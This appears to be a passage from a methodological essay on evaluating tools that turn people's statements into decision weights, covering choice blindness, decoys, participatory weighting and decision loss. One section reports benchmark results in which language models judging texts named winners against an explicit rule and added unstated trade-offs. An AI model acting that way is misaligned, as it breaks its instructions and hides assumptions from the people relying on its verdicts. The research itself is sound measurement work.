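The participants in the slider experiment had also filled in the questionnaire. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared each person's slider weights with their questionnaire scores for the 47 people who were free to move every slider. The average correlation was 0.39. It was positive for 94% of them but statistically significant for only 38%, partly because a correlation across 19 values has to reach about 0.46 to be significant.

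A translator that perfectly reproduced everyone's questionnaire answers would score only 0.39 on average if the evaluator used the sliders as the label, and so would one that reproduced the sliders if the questionnaire were the label. For a person whose two sets of answers correlate at 0.39, a translator could put both sets on the same scale and average them, and the resulting weights would correlate at 0.83 with each set, even though the person never gave those weights.

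Some of the gap must be noise. Suppose people who repeated either task a week later gave answers that correlated at 0.7 with their first ones. Then even someone who wanted a feed that exactly matched their personal values would show a correlation of about 0.7, not 1. Correcting for this noise would raise the observed 0.39 to 0.39/0.7, or about 0.56. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but an evaluator could measure the real figure by asking some speakers twice. Part of the remaining gap may come from the difference between the two methods, since people give different weights when asked in a different way.

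People may also want a feed that differs from their personal values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 13 other people to think aloud while they moved the sliders. One cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down, expecting Twitter users to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Another turned up the achievement slider to see more posts about AI. Both were choosing what they wanted to read, which the questionnaire did not cover, so neither had made a mistake.

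For a translator that ranks feeds, the sliders are therefore the better label, provided people understand what the sliders do. One participant found it unclear how some of the values would affect the ranking. The questionnaire better suits a translator meant to describe a person's values in general. If someone writes "I care deeply about nature", a high weight would be a fair translation but could still produce a feed they don't want. The evaluator needs to tell both the speaker and the translator what the weights will be used for.

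Even the correlation of 0.39 may overstate how well the two instruments agree about an individual, because many people have similar priorities. In the first experiment, independent thought was among the values tested for 84 of the 141 participants, and power for only four. One person's sliders would therefore probably correlate somewhat with a stranger's questionnaire. If that correlation were 0.30, most of the 0.39 would reflect shared priorities.

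### Approving answers that are not one's own

The main objection to relying on approval is that people often approve things they did not choose, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, which Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave reasons for choices they had not made.

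Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, swapped moral statements instead of photographs. They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey on a clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come off, and two of the statements they had rated now said the opposite. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

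Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either straight away or when the researchers asked about them afterwards. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, but participants did not correct 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

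The closest parallel to approving a set of weights is an experiment from the 2010 Swedish election. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) had 113 voters answer 12 questions that divided the left and right coalitions, then secretly altered about seven of each person's answers. The voters explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of those. They then added up their answers with the experimenter to see which coalition they favoured, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Like a set of weights, the total summarised many separate judgements, and few people went back to check them.

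Hall and colleagues also report that 10% of the voters moved from one coalition to the other, and 19% went from supporting one to being undecided. They report that 48% were willing to consider switching, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Voting intentions hardly changed in a control group with unaltered answers.

Later experiments have confirmed that people miss many alterations, but not that this changes how they vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the study before an Argentine presidential election. In the face-to-face version, 56 people noticed 40% of the altered answers, and nobody switched candidate. In a larger online version, people missed 55% of 4,848 altered answers, although the researchers had moved them only slightly past the middle of the scale. About 5% of the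 people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain.

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they didn't correct the alterations. An evaluator should therefore ask speakers how sure they are as well as whether they agree.

Correction rates vary widely between experiments. In a study Pärnamets reported, 118 people corrected 58.4% of their altered political answers. Wu had 50 people compare replies written by AI and later showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants detected only 9% of 200 swaps, perhaps because the replies were unfamiliar and their actual choice was no longer on the screen.

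None of these experiments tested weights, and people could be better or worse at spotting wrong ones. Participants believed they were looking at their own earlier answers, whereas someone who receives weights from a translator knows that a machine produced them and may be more critical. But most people have a clearer opinion about income tax than about whether a commute should count for 0.44 or 0.70. The experiments show that people can sincerely approve something that does not represent them, but an evaluator would have to measure how often this happens with weights.

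Asking again later may not solve the problem. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that false feedback about people's own answers could change their attitudes for up to a week. In Scientific American, the researchers describe how participants who had favoured higher climate taxes on consumer goods became more likely to be undecided or opposed. A speaker who accepts the wrong weights today may therefore endorse them next week because they accepted them the first time.

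Explaining the answer seems to strengthen the effect. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reports that attitudes changed most among participants who were free to justify the false answers at length. Evaluators often ask people why they approve of a result, partly to make them think harder. It would be safer to record the speaker's own trade-offs before showing them any weights, and to ask for reasons only after the last question about acceptance.

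### Adding a decoy

Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, have a control group that shows what is missing from most tests of approval. They asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, then secretly moved many of the ratings towards the middle for 69 of them. When these participants saw a total that called them open-minded, 94% justified it as their own view. In the control group, 90% justified their real total. An evaluator who had seen only the 90% would have thought it was strong support for the survey. (The altered total did not change how competent people thought the candidates were, so they had accepted a description of themselves without changing the judgement behind it.)

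The remedy is to show speakers a *decoy*, a set of weights that is not theirs, and measure how often they accept it. Suppose 90% of speakers accept the weights a translator produced for them, and 80% accept weights it produced for somebody else. Then only ten percentage points of the acceptance depend on whose weights they are. If each speaker either recognizes their own weights or answers without regard to whose they are, about one in ten recognizes their own.

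Another way to see the problem is to ask how much a yes tells the evaluator. Suppose that speakers see their own weights half the time and a decoy half the time, and accept their own 90% of the time. The chance that a set of weights they have accepted is their own is then

0.9 / (0.9 + share of decoys accepted)

| Own weights accepted | Decoys accepted | Chance that accepted weights are the speaker's own |
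|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |

Before the speaker answered, the chance was 50%. With the most accommodating speakers in the table, a yes raises it by only three points.

If 18 of 20 speakers accept their own weights and 16 of another 20 accept decoys, the difference could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a real difference between 90% and 80% acceptance would take about 200 speakers in each group.

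Weights from another speaker make the best all-round decoy, because they come from the same translator and look equally plausible. Suppose the flat-hunter's weights select C, and another speaker's weight of 0.70 on the commute selects B. The evaluator shows each person both flats in random order, with explanations the translator wrote in the same style. If everybody likes B's kitchen, both people will say yes to B, though only one person's weights selected it. That adds one yes for a person's own weights and one for the decoy, so the kitchen's appeal cancels out.

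A decoy also has to lead to a different result. Weights of 0.44 and 0.52 both select C, so a speaker who accepts both has not missed anything that matters for this choice. Equal weights or the average of everybody's weights make a harder test, which can show whether the translator has learned anything about the individual. Reversing the weights makes the test too easy, since almost anyone would notice a recommendation that ignored the one thing they had mentioned.

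The wording of the question also matters. If the evaluator asks about each flat separately, people who like to be agreeable will accept both. If the evaluator asks them to choose between the flats, they have to weigh rent against time, which is where the two sets of weights differ. Some people may dislike both flats or have no preference, so the evaluator should also offer "neither" and "no difference" as answers.

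Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment could include a decoy with little extra work. The researchers would rank the same posts once with the participant's slider settings and once with another participant's, then ask the participant which feed came from their own settings and which they would rather read. Since false feedback can have lasting effects, the researchers should tell participants at the end which feed was the decoy.

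### When the weights decide for other people

The flat-hunter's approval carries authority because they will pay the rent and make the journey. Suppose instead a housing officer uses weights to rank applicants for subsidised flats, with 0.7 for time on the waiting list and 0.3 for need. The officer may recognise these weights, prefer them to any decoy and endorse them a year later. The weights would then be an accurate translation of the officer's values, but a family in urgent need could still ask why those values should decide.

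In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let several affected groups set the weights together. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff choose which organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, receives each donation, and volunteers drive it there. At the time, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas, because many donors are there.

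The researchers recruited staff, donors, volunteers and people who worked for the receiving organisations. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in eight ways, including travel time, local poverty, access to fresh food and the time since the last donation. A program fitted weights to each person's choices, much like the logit model for the flats. Participants could then write their own scoring rule.

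Fifteen people completed both tasks and chose between the two models of themselves. The researchers labeled the models X and Y, drew both as graphs, and showed participants every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. Because both models came from the participant, the choice was between two versions of the same person's views. The test does not show whether participants would have noticed a stranger's model.

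One participant from a receiving organisation chose his own rule over the fitted model, although his rule matched 76% of his test choices and the model matched 90%. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, not from individual cases, and he did not trust his own answers to the pairs. An evaluator who judged by predictive accuracy would have given him weights he rejected. A member of staff chose the fitted model over her own rule. Her rule favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time, and she thought the model reflected what mattered most in practice.

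The researchers used each model to rank all the possible recipients of a donation. They then combined the rankings with the *Borda rule*, a standard voting method. With m recipients, the one in place k of a ranking received m − k points, and the recipient with the most points overall came first. The rule does not determine how many votes each person should get. All but one of the participants thought the number should depend on people's roles, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, receiving organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

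Those shares can decide the outcome. Imagine three possible recipients, one nearby, one in the poorest area and one in between. Suppose staff and donors rank the nearby recipient first and the one in the poorest area last, while volunteers and receiving organisations rank them in the opposite order. The final system contained models of three staff members, six donors, six volunteers and eight people from receiving organisations.

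| How the votes are divided | Nearby | In between | Poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| By role, 100 votes in all | 114 points | 100 points | 86 points |
| One vote per model, 23 in all | 18 points | 23 points | 28 points |

When votes are weighted by role, each staff member's model gets about 15 votes and each receiving organisation's model gets three, so the nearby recipient wins. If each model had one vote instead, the food would go to the poorest area. Someone still has to set weights when people participate, because the groups themselves now have weights. In this case the participants set those too, and gave staff more votes mostly because staff knew the whole operation.

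People agreed on the direction of many weights. Lee and colleagues report that everyone gave priority to areas with more poverty and less access to food, and that distance was among the top three factors for every group on average. The groups differed in how much weight they gave each factor, with staff weighting travel time and the date of the last donation much more heavily than the other factors and the other groups spreading their weights more evenly. Participants were also divided over whether larger or smaller organisations should come first.

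One volunteer objected when she saw that staff had given little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She trusted the charity less as a result, and wondered whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had. She still called the algorithm fair because people had built it collectively, and was glad that a member of staff would make the final decision. An evaluator who asked only whether the system was fair would have learned that she accepted the procedure, but not that she objected to some of the weights.

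Staff had expected volunteers to care mainly about travel time, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave the needs of recipients equal weight. One staff member suggested she had been hearing only from the people who complained. If the charity had set the volunteers' weights itself, it would probably have got them wrong.

Lee and colleagues then ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations. The median poverty rate in the recipients' areas was 21.6%, compared with 18.3% under the staff's actual decisions, and the median distance was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The model also spread donations more evenly. These results do not depend on anybody's approval, but they come from a simulation, and the charity had not yet used the system.

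The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for these recipients, who generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked. Staff at the receiving organisations spoke for them instead. The participants were also nearly all white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely. These limits are understandable in a first trial, but the recipients perhaps have the most at stake. Someone who relies on a food pantry may not know how far the volunteers drive, but they could say whether a poor neighbourhood or one without a decent shop should come first.

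## Scoring when several sets of weights are defensible

Even after careful questioning, the flat-hunter may have more than one defensible commute weight. Their points out of 100 implied 15 euros a minute, while their priced answer implied 8. An evaluator who treats one of these as the correct answer will mark a translator down for agreeing with the other. The evaluator can instead keep every weight that is defensible given the flat-hunter's words and choices, and check whether the choice of flat depends on which one is used.

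### Turning statements into limits

Each statement becomes an inequality. Let w be the weight on commute when comparing flats A, B and C, so rent gets 1 − w. If "a short commute matters more to me than rent" refers to the ranges on this list, then saving 40 minutes is worth at least as much as saving 400 euros, so w is at least 0.5.

Past choices can also limit the range of weights. Suppose the flat-hunter once paid an extra 60 euros a month to live ten minutes closer to work, and another time refused to pay 120 euros for the same saving. If both choices followed their trade-off, each minute saved is worth between 6 and 12 euros a month, and w lies between 0.375 and 0.55.

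To compare two flats, the evaluator subtracts one flat's ratings from the other's. C rates 0.375 lower than A for rent and 0.5 higher for the commute, so the difference is x = (−0.375, 0.5), and C's lead over A is

w·x = (1 − w) × (−0.375) + w × 0.5

At w = 0.375 the lead is −0.05, so A wins. At w = 0.55 it is 0.10, so C wins. The range from the minimum lead to the maximum includes both negative and positive values, so the two past choices do not settle which of these flats is better.

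| What the speaker has revealed | Commute weight | C's lead over A | C's lead over B | Flats that could be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | −0.38 to 0.50 | −0.50 to 0.63 | A, B or C |
| The sentence, applied to this list | 0.50 to 1 | 0.06 to 0.50 | −0.50 to 0.06 | B or C |
| The two past choices | 0.375 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.20 | A or C |
| The sentence and the choices | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.06 | C |

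*Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls an option *necessarily preferred* to another if it is at least as good under every compatible way of valuing them, and *possibly preferred* if it is at least as good under at least one. In the last row, C is necessarily preferred to both other flats.

With more attributes, the same test works as long as every limit on the weights is a linear inequality. The smallest and largest leads then occur at corners of the set, and a linear program can find them. Trying a few typical weights is not enough, because the weights that reverse the choice may be at the edge of the set.

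The last row of the table picks the right flat, but its set of weights leaves out the right one, 0.44. The limit taken from the sentence is wrong because the flat-hunter did not have these ranges in mind. If flat D is on the list, the same reading of the sentence means only that a minute is worth at least 5 euros. That is true of this person, but it rules out no weights that the past choices allow, so A and C both remain possible. An evaluator should therefore turn a sentence into a limit only when the speaker knew the ranges. The past choices don't have this problem because they came with amounts.

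Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Programming* reviews the methods analysts use when several sets of weights are defensible, and points out that they can often give useful advice without exact weights.

### Verdicts that depend on an unstated trade-off

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the interval test to language models that judge texts by several criteria. In its example, someone asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while reply B picks one and uses no more than 12 words. Each reply meets two of the four criteria. If A's criteria get weights of 0.35 each and B's get 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

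Anyone who names a winner here has added a view about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion* when a judge names a winner without declaring that view. The term describes the judge's output, not its reasoning or intentions.

TradeoffBench measures how often this happens, using simple exercises such as additions and unit conversions. A program checks each answer on five pass-or-fail criteria. In the main test, the models saw only which of two answers was better on each criterion. Their instructions were to name one answer the winner if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to reply "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted. The instructions banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

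Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, correctly handled all 2,855 pairs in which the criteria did not conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, the rate at which they still named a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

Many of these verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Whenever Mistral-Small-24B named a winner, it chose the answer listed first, so none of its verdicts stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two. Across the six models, 577 verdicts did stay the same, and all of them favored the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the choice that equal weights would produce and that the instructions had banned.

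Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicting criteria. They also got all 3,402 other cases right, so they had not simply answered "underdetermined" every time.

Pan and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, using 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt did not specify how to trade off the criteria, it named one in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 of those (29.8% of all cases), it gave no premise that would justify the choice. It named a winner much more often when one answer led on more criteria: in 5% of cases when each answer led on one criterion, and in 96% when the split was four to one.

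The 29.8% may partly reflect how the model reports its verdicts. The prompt allowed an explanation but did not ask for a trade-off, and 52 of the 119 replies contained no explanation. A prompt that asked for the premise might well get it. The output format also changed along with the rule, so the comparison between 0 and 176 does not isolate the rule's effect.

### The right rule with someone else's scores

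A verdict can follow the no-conflict rule and still contradict the person's own choice. Pan and colleagues showed this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two replies for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then say which is better overall. A program applied the rule to each person's own scores on the three criteria. Among 2,707 comparisons, its verdict was the opposite of the person's overall choice in 0.6%. When the researchers replaced the person's scores with the average of the other three people's, disagreement rose to 28.8%. It was about as high with a single other person's scores, so averaging did not cause the increase.

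The 0.6% makes the rule look a little better than it is, because someone who has just rated one reply at least as good on every criterion is unlikely to choose the other overall. But the 28.8% still shows how poor a substitute another person's scores can be for the speaker's own.

Language models had a similar difficulty. On 23 pairs where all four people saw the same conflict between criteria, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies, despite an explicit rule against naming one when criteria conflict. Those 16 replies did follow the rule, but the model had scored the criteria differently from the people, and its scores showed no conflict.

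This result also applies to translated values whenever someone has to judge an attribute. A letting agent and the flat-hunter will agree that the rent is 950 euros, but they may disagree about whether the street is quiet. Applying perfect weights to the agent's ratings could still lead to the wrong flat. The evaluator should get the speaker's own ratings for such attributes, or at least test the weights and the ratings separately.

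The interval test and the requirement to declare a premise also apply here. The flat-hunter's sentence doesn't support any particular weight for the commute, so a translator that assigns 0.7 has added an assumption. It can't avoid this if the task requires a single weight, but it can state the assumption that a minute is worth about 23 euros.

The TradeoffBench percentages apply only to judging texts. The models there had to withhold a verdict under a strict rule, whereas a translator is told to produce weights. To measure a comparable rate for translators, an evaluator could give them statements that do not settle the choice, allow "cannot tell" as an answer, and count how often they pick an option without stating a trade-off.

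### What a wrong weight costs

In symbols, the decision loss is

loss(ŵ) = V(x*) − V(x̂)

Here ŵ is the translator's set of weights, and x̂ is the option that scores highest under it. V is an option's value under the speaker's true weights, and x* is the option with the highest V.

Any commute weight between 3/7 and 5/9 (about 0.43 and 0.56) selects C, so a translator that answers 0.54 loses nothing, although it is 0.10 away from the true weight. An answer of 0.40 is only 0.04 away, but it selects A, which loses 10 euros a month. The answer of 0.40 therefore scores better on average error but worse on decision loss.

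That ranking depends on which flats are on the list. Suppose the agent adds flat E, at 1,100 euros and 15 minutes from work, which leaves the ranges unchanged. At the flat-hunter's 8 euros a minute, rent and commute together come to 1,220 euros for E and 1,190 for C, so C is still best. But a weight of 0.54 implies 11.74 euros a minute, which now puts E first, and E is 30 euros a month worse than C. A weight of 0.40 still puts A first, which is 10 euros a month worse than C.

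*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives a reason to recover the weights themselves, which is that a limit on the loss for one set of feasible policies generally doesn't apply to another, whereas weights close to the true ones remain close when the policies change. If a translator's weights will rank only one list, an evaluator should measure the loss on that list. If people will reuse the weights, the evaluator should test them on many lists and also report how far off they are.

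*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that, in its model, if the absolute errors in the weights add up to no more than ε, the decision loss is at most 2ε. The same limit holds for the flats. With a commute weight of 0.40, each of the two weights is off by 0.044, so the loss can be at most 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. A full point is worth 720 euros to the flat-hunter, which makes the limit 128 euros. The actual loss is 10 euros, so the limit rules out very large losses but is a poor estimate of the actual one.

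Evaluators who average over many decisions also have to allow for different stakes. *Internal Pluralism* divides the average loss by the average gap between the best and worst options. For flats A to C, that gap is 90 euros, and the loss from choosing A is 11% of it. Adding flat D, which nobody wants, widens the gap to 350 euros, so the same loss becomes 3%. It is safer to remove options that are worse than another option in every respect before dividing, and to report the loss in euros as well.

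### When equal weights do nearly as well

A translator that ignored the flat-hunter's sentence and always gave both attributes 0.5 would choose C and have no decision loss. Any test of decisions therefore needs equal weights as a baseline, and this baseline is often hard to beat.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) collected evidence from tasks such as predicting how well graduate students would do. At the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The correlation was 0.38 on new cases for weights fitted to half of the students, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights in three of the four datasets that allowed the comparison. The exception was psychiatric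 diagnosis, where the correlation was 0.46 for fitted weights and 0.34 for equal weights.

Fitted weights reflect chance patterns in a small sample, and Dawes suggests that they need 15 or 20 cases per attribute before they do better than equal weights. Equal weights avoid this problem, provided someone knows which direction is better on each attribute and puts the attributes on a common scale. Small departures from the best weights also make little difference to the predictions, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum".

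Predicting how everyone will do is a different task from choosing one option, however. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that equal weights work well when good levels tend to go together, as high grades and high test scores do. Once a chooser has discarded the options that are worse in every respect, the remaining ones usually offer more of one good thing and less of another. With two attributes on a common scale, the correlation between equally weighted scores and correct scores is

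r = √((1 + ρ) / (2 − 4(1 − ρ)w(1 − w)))

where w is the true weight of one attribute and ρ is the correlation between the attributes across the options. Suppose one attribute should count three times as much as the other. If the attributes are unrelated, r is 0.89. If ρ is −0.93, r falls to about 0.35. Among flats A, B and C, the correlation between the rent and commute ratings is −0.99.

Scores that correlate highly with the true scores can still lead to a poor choice. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) gives a made-up example of a buyer choosing among four cars, whose true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Equal weights produce scores that correlate at 0.90 with the true ones but rank the wrong car first, so the buyer loses 17.3% of the value they could have had.

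Dawes and McClelland draw different lessons from a decision in 1970s Denver, where policymakers could not agree on how to weigh the criteria for new police ammunition, including its power to stop an attacker and the injuries it caused. Two researchers weighted the criteria equally and found a bullet that all sides accepted. Dawes presents this as a success for simple addition. McClelland calculates that only three of the 80 bullets could have come first under any weights on stopping power and injury, and that equal weights choose the middle one. Someone whose true weight on stopping power was 0.7 would get only 65% of the value available to them from that bullet. Both points can be right, because the equal weights were a settlement between groups who disagreed and were not meant to represent one person's values.

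Getting the order of the weights right removes much of the risk. McClelland describes a scheme for rating 24 cars on 11 attributes, in which equal weights lost 13% of the possible value and weights based only on rank lost nothing. In every case simulated in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, equal weights did substantially worse than rank-based weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found that the rank-order centroid, which Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also used, was the most accurate of three rank formulas. That formula never selects C for the flat-hunter, so an evaluation should include rank-based weights as another baseline and not use them to replace the label.

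Baselines also show which speakers a test needs. If everyone in it wants roughly what the flat-hunter wants, equal weights of 0.5 will look like an excellent translation. But for someone who would pay 23.33 euros a minute, B is the best flat, and choosing C, as equal weights do, costs them 217 euros a month.

### Sets that never commit

A translator that returns admissible sets can avoid errors by making them too wide to be useful. If it returns "anything from 0 to 1" for every weight, it will never exclude the truth or select the wrong flat. The remedy is to report *coverage*, the share of choices that the set decides, together with the error rate among those choices.

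Pan and colleagues did this with HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare AI systems on four criteria and then name an overall winner. They applied several rules to 30,425 comparisons. The last column below, recalculated from their counts, shows the error rate among the choices that each row adds to the row above. All error rates exclude comparisons that people called a tie.

| Weights allowed | Share decided | Errors among all decided | Errors among newly decided |
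|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-offs (one side at least as good on every criterion) | 78.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Each weight between 0.20 and 0.40 | 80.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights only | 87.8% | 1.9% | 13.1% |

Narrowing the set of weights can never reverse a choice that the wider set already decides. It can only decide additional choices, which tend to be harder. The overall error rate hides this because in 78% of these comparisons the criteria did not conflict, and almost any weights would have given the same answer. An evaluator should report the comparisons with conflicting criteria separately, since only they test how trade-offs were translated into weights.

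A narrow set of weights can also be wrong because of how the evaluator obtained it. For 80 people in MultiPref, Pan and colleagues derived limits on the weights from up to four of each person's earlier choices, much as the two past choices limited the flat-hunter's weight. The limits decided 110 more comparisons than the no-conflict rule. The person had a preference in 106 of these, and 16 of those verdicts (15.1%) were wrong. That is far better than guessing, but much worse than the 0.7% error rate on comparisons without a conflict. For two people, no set of weights fitted all their choices. Doubling the maximum to eight choices did not help, as that number rose to four.

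These sets include only weights that fit every choice exactly. An evaluator can allow for inconsistent choices by widening the limits slightly, or by keeping weights that fit nearly all the choices. If no weights fit, the evaluator should go back to the speaker, because either the speaker made a mistake in an answer or the additive model doesn't fit their values.

### When the set does not decide

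When a set leaves several options open, the translator can ask the speaker. Whether asking is better than guessing depends on how much questions and mistakes cost. The next table compares three imaginary translators on 100 choices. A mistake costs 40 euros on average, and a question always leads to the best option.

| Choices made without asking | Mistakes | Total cost if a question costs 1 euro | 5 euros | 10 euros |
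|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 405 euros | 425 euros | 450 euros |
| 40 | 1 | 100 euros | 340 euros | 640 euros |
| 0 | 0 | 100 euros | 500 euros | 1,000 euros |

A translator that never commits to a set of weights scores well only when the penalty for asking questions is close to zero. Someone has to decide how large a penalty to give each minute of the speaker's attention, but publishing coverage and errors lets other people recalculate the score with their own penalty.

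The best question is the one that could settle the choice. After the two past choices, the flat-hunter's price per minute lies between 6 and 12 euros, and either A or C could be best. Asking whether they would pay 90 euros to save ten minutes splits that range in half. They would say no, which leaves 6 to 9 euros and both flats still possible. If instead they were asked whether the 20 minutes between A and C are worth 150 euros a month, they would say yes, which settles the choice. Their answer might be unreliable, because the saving is worth 160 euros to them, only slightly more than 150, but for the same reason a wrong answer would cost them only 10 euros.

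*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) tests ways to choose questions so that the best option can be found with fewer judgements. Its method had a lower average decision loss than an established alternative in all six simulated scenarios when both used the same stopping rule. Only the difference in larger problems with the noisiest answers was clear after correction for multiple tests. Choosing questions cleverly seems to help most when people answer erratically.

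### Whose trade-offs measure the loss

The more basic objection to decision loss is that it assumes the answer. Calculating that A costs the flat-hunter 10 euros a month requires the figure of 8 euros a minute, and the evaluation was meant to establish whether anybody could determine that figure.

An evaluator can't remove this dependence but can show how much it matters by calculating the loss under each defensible standard, such as each of the flat-hunter's two original answers.

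| Flat chosen | Loss at 8 euros a minute | Loss at 15 euros a minute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 euros | 200 euros |
| B | 90 euros | none |
| C | none | 50 euros |

A translator that selects A is wrong by either standard, and the evaluator can say so without deciding which standard is right. Whether C or B is better depends on the standard, so a fair report gives the losses under both.

If the speaker has to choose without revising their answers, they can pick the flat with the smallest worst-case loss, which is C at 50 euros. C's loss stays within that limit at any price between 8 and 15 euros, because each flat's worst case is at one end of the range. Decision analysts call this rule *minimax regret*. The robust choice in the hospital study followed a different rule and had the best worst-case score. Neither rule is neutral, since someone has to decide to guard against the worst case and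 choose which trade-offs to include.

### A short protocol

An evaluation of translated values can follow five steps.

1. **State the ranges.** Publish the scales, the scoring formula and the options, and give them to both the speaker and the translator. If the ranges will change, use a rate of exchange as the label.
2. **Name the authority.** Specify whether the label comes from the experimenter, a panel or the speaker, and why that person or group is entitled to decide. Use experimenters for direction, readers for what a sentence can mean, and the speaker for the size of their own trade-offs. Where the weights affect other people, include those people.
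3. **Collect at least two standards.** For example, ask the speaker to price an improvement and to make a dozen choices, before they see any output. Repeat some questions to find out how much their answers vary. Show them the conflicts and let them revise, and keep the original answers.
4. **Report sets.** Give the weights that each standard allows and those that satisfy all of them, if there are any. Require the translator to declare any trade-off it has added. Report coverage and errors together, with separate figures for choices in which the attributes conflict.
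5. **Test decisions.** Run the weights on several lists, including some the speaker has not seen, and calculate the loss under each standard. Compare the translator with equal weights, rank-based weights and another speaker's weights. Where the set leaves more than one option open, count a question that would settle the choice as a correct response, and charge for the speaker's time.
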